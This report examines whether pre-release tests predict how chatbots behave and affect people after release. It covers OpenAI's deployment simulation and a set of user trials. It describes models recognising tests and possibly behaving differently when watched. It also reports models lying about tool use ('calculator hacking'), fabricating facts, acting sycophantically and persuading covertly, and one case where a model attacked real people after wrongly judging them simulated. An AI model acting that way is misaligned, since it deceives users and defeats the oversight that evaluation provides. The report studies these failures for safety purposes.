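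The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives three reasons for the evaluation gap between pre-release tests and behaviour after release. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail.

In one of two studies cited as evidence that scores predict behaviour poorly, researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Standard benchmarks missed these errors, but the researchers found them by testing, so a better test before release could have caught them.

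The other study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, by Bhimani, Miller and colleagues (2025), evaluated an AI phone agent that educates patients and follows up on their care. Bengio and colleagues describe it as showing that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 "real interactions". These were over 307,000 calls between the agent and more than 6,200 American nurses and doctors. Nurses reviewed the errors that callers flagged, and physicians settled the difficult cases. The share of correct advice rose from about 80 percent in the first version to 99.38 percent in the fourth.

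Clinicians, not patients, made those calls to test the system before deployment, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the agent's developer, Hippocratic AI. The study is a very large pre-deployment evaluation and a good argument for having experts test a product at length, but it does not measure a gap between performance in tests and in use. The developer also reports that 99.9 percent of calls with real patients were free of errors. That figure comes from a later version and counts calls instead of advice, so comparing it with 99.38 percent would not measure the gap either.

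A developer probably would not learn how its model will treat users by running more benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, programming and knowledge. Five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of about four points, so a developer that runs 40 such tests may learn little more than it would from five. To find out how the model will treat users, the developer has to forecast that behaviour before release and then measure it in the same way afterwards.

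### Deployment simulation in five steps

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, OpenAI's method for forecasting how a model will behave after release. The method reruns real earlier conversations with the unreleased model.

1. **Sample earlier conversations.** Staff pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
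2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The new model answers the chosen message in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Search for new failures.** A program goes through the new replies looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. **Estimate rates.** Staff fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts how often each one occurs. That rate is the forecast.
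5. **Check the forecast after release.** Staff apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model. They check whether they missed a new kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the direction they forecast, and how close the forecast was.

Suppose a student worked on an essay with GPT-5.2. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI could give it the conversation up to the student's last question and grade its answer. The student would never see that answer, so a bad one could not hurt them.

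In the study's notation, *r*(*X* → *Y*) is the rate of a failure when model *X* continues conversations that people had with model *Y*, and *r*(*X*) is the rate when people actually use *X*. The method assumes these two rates are roughly equal.

Random sampling is what makes a forecast possible. OpenAI's usual safety tests, by contrast, use difficult prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them.

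### What the forecasts got right

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. GPT-5 was the starting point, so they made forecasts for the three later releases.

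The researchers could compare deployment simulation with OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts in the nine of 20 categories that the prompts covered. A failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common in only 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent) and the difficult prompts in seven (54 percent). The methods disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of those five were about extremism, where no model had failed on any of the difficult prompts, so the prompts could not predict a change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine.

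Testing a model on difficult prompts can mislead, as it did for help with violent crime. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on those prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, but in real use it fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly forecast a fall. The new model had apparently become worse at handling the requests that had caused earlier models to fail, but better at handling the ones people usually make.

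Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 across all 60 combinations of category and release, measured on a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling as equally large. The correlation is high partly because some failures are always far more common than others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

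The search for new failures was tested once and succeeded. GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web, a habit the researchers call calculator hacking. When they later ran the search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found the habit, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

### Where the forecasts failed

GPT-5.4 was the hardest test because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 categories.

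| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

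The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they increased, and it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

The two failures most closely related to long-run effects, emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, both became more common, although the simulation had forecast a slight fall in each. For emotional reliance, the forecast was 106,000 failures per billion replies and the actual rate was 321,000. A developer that relied on this forecast would have released the model believing that emotional reliance was becoming less common.

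Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The researchers scored each forecast *p* against the *K* failures they found in *N* replies with a penalty:

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The penalty is larger the more surprising the result would be if the forecast were true. The simulation had a lower penalty than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where the rate changed less. The method is therefore most useful for behaviours whose rates change a lot, but a developer does not know beforehand which behaviours those will be.

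The timing also weakens the evidence a little. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and revised them on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The March forecasts did not beat either comparison by a statistically significant margin. The revised forecasts beat the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.006). After seeing the results, however, the team found and corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. The correction reduced the simulation's advantage (*p* = 0.047), and the team does not present the final result as confirmation.

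### Sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people's conversations have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use as well as conversations with GPT-5.2. Any difference between its simulated and real replies in the GPT-5.4 conversations had to come from the simulation, while any difference between its simulated replies to the two sets had to come from the conversations.

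The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold one. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference in how they generated replies, which they have since corrected. But the simulation's errors sometimes partly cancelled out the other errors, so removing them could make some forecasts worse. Measuring whether the correction helped, and by how much, will require another blinded forecast.

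Conversations also change with the seasons and the news. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users did not cause all of this variation. The researchers now think sampling only the most recent conversations would be better.

An error in the grader is harder to notice. The same grader measures the rate before and after release, so if it misses half of all replies that encourage emotional reliance, it will do so both times, and the forecast will look accurate. Checking a forecast against real use therefore does not establish construct validity, meaning that the grader measures what it is supposed to measure. For dishonesty, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, so it may miss more cases if future models reveal less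 in that reasoning.

The method is likely to miss very rare failures. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the search for new failures could rule out only those that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies, and only if it catches every kind of failure that appears ten times or more. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, which would make the method more like tail forecasting.

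Earlier conversations are also harder to replay when they involve tools. An AI agent may call other programs hundreds of times in one task, and the programs' responses depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that testers want to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex, its programming agent.

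A judging model then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was that day, a store of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so a different judge might detect differences that it missed.

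### Models that recognise a test

Using real conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, its score will overstate how well it behaves with users. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1 percent of the prompts it takes for real and to none that it takes for a test. If it recognises 90 percent of the test prompts, testers will measure a rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the rate users will experience.

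Ordinary tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort complete conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the conversations from each ordinary test as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real ones. The tests contained obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with school assignments.

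In 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in only 0.018 percent of real conversations. In simulated deployment, both this rate and the share of conversations labelled as tests were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

That comparison was fairly easy because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model might detect that another model had written the earlier replies. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being tested 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use, so the change of model seems to have had little effect on how often it did so.

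Testers can also check how easily models can recognise their existing tests as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures this for a particular benchmark, and also measures how well a particular model detects tests. A developer could use it to decide which scores to trust less.

### Awareness in the latest models

Models that recognise a test do not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 percent depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. It also cites later work in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

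Those results give some reassurance about earlier models, but models' awareness of being tested has been rising, and they do not always mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. It said so in 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent, so a tester who searched only for explicit remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

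Anthropic now also looks inside the model for signs that it is aware of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it examined the model's internal activity in automated tests of behaviour and scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that treating the situation as a test was connected to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures come from automated tests, so they are not rates for ordinary conversations.

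The blogger cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives almost no information on whether awareness of being tested made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Developers need to know this when deciding whether to release a model. If awareness changed the model's choices in 43 percent of transcripts but only made it slightly more polite, the test results would still be a good guide to its behaviour in use. They would not be a good guide if awareness stopped the model from doing something dangerous.

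At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators will need access to models' internal workings, since a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless until its release.

A model can also wrongly conclude that its situation is simulated, with worse results. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm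 real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The investigators recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seemed to think nothing was real.

### Who can make such forecasts

Companies with a popular chatbot are best placed to make these forecasts, because they have millions of recent conversations and can check their forecasts after release. Even OpenAI's sample included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

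Other companies can simulate their own services. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught agents that failed to use their tools properly. Nubank replaces any tool that could change a customer's account with an imitation, so the simulation cannot show what would happen in the bank's real systems. The bank therefore runs live tests after the simulation.

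Outside researchers cannot see private conversations but can use public collections. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9 percent of comparisons between two models, the forecasts correctly predicted which would do better, where guessing would give 50 percent.

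Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error for the dishonesty-related categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

These results are good enough for a rough warning. An outsider could notice that a new model encourages emotional reliance several times as often as its predecessor, but could not reliably detect a rise of 50 percent. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may also be a poorer guide to Claude or Gemini. An outsider can complete only the first four steps, because only the company can measure the real rate needed to check the forecast. Companies could make outside forecasts much more useful by publishing these rates a few weeks after each release.

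### What earlier conversations leave out

Earlier conversations contain only what people thought to ask earlier models. If a new model can run someone's household accounts for months, those conversations won't show what happens when it does. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) makes a comparison with medicines, whose unexpected side effects and unapproved uses are almost impossible to foresee before release. Monitoring can bring such discoveries into later tests. Once people have found a new use for a chatbot, their conversations will enter the sample for the next forecast, but too late to improve the forecast for the model they were using.

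The method also regenerates just one reply, so it misses how users and models adapt to each other. If a new model is warmer than the old one, a lonely user may confide more in it, and the model may become warmer still. After 20 such exchanges, the conversation may be unlike any in the old records. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But those forecasts were of how often single replies break a rule, so longer simulations may still help with harm that builds up over weeks. They need a program to play the user, though, and its reactions may differ from a real person's.

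Finally, forecasting a model's replies does not show how they will affect the people who read them. OpenAI could use students' past conversations about their essays to estimate how often its next model will write the whole essay when a student asks for help with the outline. But only research on students could show whether this weakens their ability to plan an essay.

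## Whether short trials predict long-run effects on people

A trial on people can measure effects that replaying old conversations cannot, such as whether users feel lonelier or plan worse essays. But researchers' trials of chatbots have lasted weeks, and the effects that worry people most may take years to appear. A developer who uses such a trial to decide whether to release a model has to treat its result as a surrogate outcome, so the trial helps only if that result predicts the long-run effects.

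### When a quick result can replace a slow one

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates. As *Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016) explains, a surrogate meets it if a test for the treatment's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for its effect on the real outcome. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives the condition in symbols:

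*T* ⊥ *Y* | *S*

Here *T* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome that matters. The formula means that once researchers know a person's *S*, knowing whether that person had the treatment doesn't help them predict *Y*.

Suppose half of a group of students use a homework chatbot, and all the students plan an essay without help after four weeks and again after two years. The four-week score meets Prentice's criterion if students with the same early score do equally well after two years, with or without the chatbot. If, among students who scored 60 at four weeks, the chatbot users later average 55 and the others 65, the score fails the criterion because the chatbot did harm that the score didn't reflect.

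A strong correlation between people's scores in the short trial and their later scores is not enough to show that a chatbot's short-run effect predicts its long-run effect, because good planners tend to score well both times whatever the chatbot does to them. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that people often think a strong correlation is enough.

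The criterion is especially hard to meet when the treatment continues. A four-week score can reflect only four weeks of lost practice, but the students will keep using the chatbot for another 23 months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists persistent treatments among the unsolved problems. The paper draws on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms.

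### The surrogate index

One quick measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use data on people whose long-term outcomes are already known to predict the outcome from short-term measures, then apply that prediction to the people in a new trial. With *X* for what researchers knew about each person beforehand, the index is the average long-term outcome of people with the same *S* and *X*:

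*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the comparison group.

Suppose an earlier study followed chatbot users for two years. The best prediction of their weekly hours with friends at the end was 2 + 0.8 × (their hours at week four) − 0.05 × (their attachment to the chatbot on a 100-point scale). A developer now randomly assigns people to use either its current chatbot or a warmer one for four weeks.

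| | Current chatbot | Warmer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours with friends at week four | 10 | 9.5 |
| Attachment score at week four | 44 | 50 |
| Predicted weekly hours after two years | 7.8 | 7.1 |

The index predicts that the warmer chatbot will reduce users' time with friends by 0.7 hours a week. In the trial, the reduction was only half an hour.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind such an estimate. Unconfoundedness means that the two groups in the trial do not differ in hidden ways, an assumption that random assignment satisfies. Surrogacy means that Prentice's criterion holds among people with the same background. Comparability means that the same short-term results predict the same long-term outcome in the new trial as in the earlier data.

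Random assignment does not ensure surrogacy or comparability. Surrogacy would fail if the warmer chatbot slowly made people less patient with their friends and neither measure picked this up at week four. It would also fail if shy people tend both to become attached to chatbots and to lose touch with friends. The 0.05 in the prediction would then partly reflect shyness. If a point of attachment really causes a loss of only 0.01 hours, the predicted loss shrinks from 0.7 hours to 0.46. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring this kind of confounding causes overestimates. Comparability would fail if people in the earlier study used a chatbot with no memory, and attachment to one that remembers them has different consequences.

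The method can work well when its assumptions are reasonable. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California. They found that employment data from the first six quarters could have been used to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller, as if the sample were about 2.4 times as large. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against a company's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from the real effect. In both cases, though, the early measures were early versions of the final outcome, employment or revenue. A feeling of attachment is a much less direct guide to how many friends someone will have in two years.

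### What online platforms have learned

Online platforms have extensive experience with this problem, because the largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year and wait only days or weeks for most results. The experts in the workshop agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way. At Netflix, for example, two-week and two-month results would have led to the same decision in 95 percent of 200 experiments.

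In the exceptions, the effect changed direction over time. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures. After two years they were less active, so a four-week trial would have got the direction of the long-run effect wrong. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and viewing time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but up after three months.

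Sigerson and colleagues found that reversals were more common when a company changed the quality of content, among a few other cases. Like clickbait, a sycophantic chatbot offers something pleasant now that may be worth less later. They mention only briefly that chatbots may pose a similar problem, so the parallel is a reason for suspicion rather than evidence. The platforms also mostly wanted to predict users' activity rather than their wellbeing.

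No chatbot measure appears to have met the conditions for a valid surrogate of a long-run effect on people. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) explains, for cancer trials, that validating a surrogate requires earlier studies that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. The chatbot trials ended too early to measure the final outcome. One long trial would not be enough, because learning good surrogates from experiments usually takes many long ones. Using records of ordinary users instead is risky. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

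Short trials can still show whether effects grow or fade over a few weeks, and whether a single conversation would have predicted them.

### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

The most informative trial of this kind is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user while changing as little else as possible, they identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the pattern made the model's replies warmer and more personal, so that it joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They made five versions, from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), and checked them on 297 people.

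In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. Nearly nine in ten people completed each trial.

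The table compares people who had relationship-seeking versions with those who had relationship-avoiding ones. All the measures use 100-point scales.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpfulness, average over the month | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
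| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Over time, people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the distant ones more engaging, which erased most of the relationship-seeking versions' advantage. Sadness at the end of conversations rose for everyone, by about 1.9 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. They classed 23 percent of participants as showing that pattern, and estimated that it would appear in one more person for every 23 who were given a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one. Among people who also discussed personal matters, they estimated one more for every 11.

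The growth in attachment needs careful interpretation. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly be a reaction to the study ending. Participants also felt less understood over the month. When asked at the end, 44 percent wanted to say goodbye to the model. The odds were twice those after a single conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

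After four weeks, relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on psychosocial health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05) in emotional health and 0.04 (±0.06) in social health. These results are precise for one month but much less reassuring about two years, because a loss of 0.04 standard deviations a month in emotional health would fit within the margin and would add up to almost a full standard deviation if it continued. People who discussed personal matters did end the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

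A single conversation would have poorly predicted people's responses even in the fourth week. It exaggerated how engaging people would find the warmer models. It also missed an effect on people's wish for AI companionship, since relationship-seeking made no clear difference to that wish a month later among people who had only one conversation. This matters because developers train models largely on people's reactions to single replies.

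The trial compared kinds of chatbot but had no group without one, so it cannot show whether using any of them was better or worse than using none.

### Voice, topic and heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier four-week trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

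Voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent. Random assignment supports these comparisons, but the researchers adjusted for how long people talked each day, which can distort the estimated effects because the assignment changed how long people talked. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4.

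The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. But Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to heavy use. Participants largely chose how long they used the chatbot, with daily averages ranging from one minute to almost 28, and some may have used it more because they were lonely. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later events such as a friend moving away in the second week. To test the effect of heavy use, they would have to set the amount at random, for instance by capping daily minutes for a randomly chosen group.

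Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month among participants as a whole. Again, there was no group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI discussed a personal question with it every other day for three weeks.

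At the end, people who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. But the sycophantic AI group spent no less time with others. The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so that result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

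This trial comes closest to giving developers the surrogate they need. Testers can count sycophantic replies in an afternoon, and Ibrahim and colleagues showed that changing a model's sycophancy affects something in users' lives outside the chat. A separate experiment with 592 people found a hint of the same effect after one conversation. Those who had just talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

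Lower satisfaction after three weeks is itself only a surrogate for lost friendships after three years. Some people may become impatient with their friends and later drop them, while others may get bored with the flattery, as Kirk's participants got bored with warmth.

The two trials also measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness and social contacts and found no effect on social health, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked how satisfying people found their interactions. A developer could conclude that its chatbot was harmless or harmful depending on which questionnaire it used.

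Users may not choose the safer version. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 55 percent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Short experiments have studied persuasion more than any other effect, and a recent trial tested how far their results apply to ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the voters into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and at the end, people in one of them also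 had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted about 1 percent of votes, too few to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent.

The groups differed in how open the persuasion was as well as how long it lasted, and in other ways, so the results don't show that eight weeks of persuasion does less than one conversation. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page.

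The timing of the measurements also differed. People in the open group answered immediately after their conversation, while someone in the covert group might have last seen an argument weeks before. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Opinion had shifted by 0.168 standard deviations immediately afterwards, and three weeks later the shift had shrunk to 0.101. The effect of the open conversation may have faded too, but nobody measured it again.

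Velez and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes. The share of people who encountered at least one argument against their view was 51 percentage points higher because of assignment to the covert group. Dividing the covert effect by that increase gives about 0.068 standard deviations for the people the arguments reached, still far below 0.36. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10. So neither rarity nor fading seems to explain the whole gap, although the 24-hour comparison was not randomised.

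To isolate the effect of duration, researchers would need four groups: open persuasion once, open persuasion weekly, covert persuasion once, and covert persuasion weekly. They would also have to question everyone again some months later.

The trial offers some evidence about cumulative harm. If small nudges built up, the effect should have grown over time, but weekly surveys showed no clear growth. People whose earlier conversations gave the chatbot the most openings to argue saw more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations gave it the fewest, but changed their minds no more. This is evidence against slow, unnoticed persuasion, at least from brief remarks on one policy. However, the chatbot followed a deliberately restrained instruction and had no special training in persuasion. Even so, its users were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less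 willing to recommend it.

### Persuasive power and exposure

AI is now better than experts at persuading people in a single open conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations, typically about 14 minutes long. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare. AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

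The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. This fits the weak result for covert persuasion, where the AI could add only a sentence or two.

The two studies measure different parts of the same risk. A model's effect on a population depends on how many people meet its arguments and how much those arguments change each person's views. A short experiment measures the second well because all participants are paid to have the conversation. To estimate the first, a developer needs to know what people talk about in ordinary use. Deployment simulation could help, since it shows how often a new model would raise a political argument in the conversations people already have. A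 developer that used only the result of a survey experiment would have overestimated the effect of the covert campaign by a factor of ten.

### Learning and the loss of skill

Evidence about skills is weaker, partly because researchers often measure how well people perform with a chatbot instead of what they have learned. A student with a chatbot may hand in better essays all year, whether or not her own writing has improved. To find out if it has, researchers need to compare her work without the chatbot to the work of students who never had one. The Stanford review found that few papers on AI in education can test cause and effect.

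*Brainrot* (2026) describes a small study that tested people's own understanding. Shen and Tamkin gave some of 52 novice software engineers access to an AI assistant. Those with access later understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they hadn't worked significantly faster. The harm was greatest among those who used the assistant passively. This is evidence about learning something new, and an experienced engineer who stops practising might lose skill much more slowly, or hardly at all.

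The year-long study of cancer specialists that Denton and colleagues cite is less conclusive about the loss of existing skills than their summary suggests. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 staff in a hospital group, eight of them administrators, who used an AI system (not a chatbot) for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15 percent faster, but one senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists, who draw up the treatment plans, thought they had become slower at planning by hand.

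Ehsan and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test anyone's skill at the start. Their only direct test was an informal exercise in which a couple of staff made a plan without the AI and took longer than they used to. The researchers also added a feature during the year to discourage over-reliance, so staff did not have the same system throughout. The interviews and observations are good evidence that staff worried about losing skill and changed how they worked, but they can't show how much skill anyone lost.

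They observed that a dosimetrist who had normally drafted three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. The number of drafts might be a useful surrogate for loss of skill, because a hospital could count them within weeks, long before anyone's skill had faded. Someone would still have to test whether drafting fewer plans makes planners worse.

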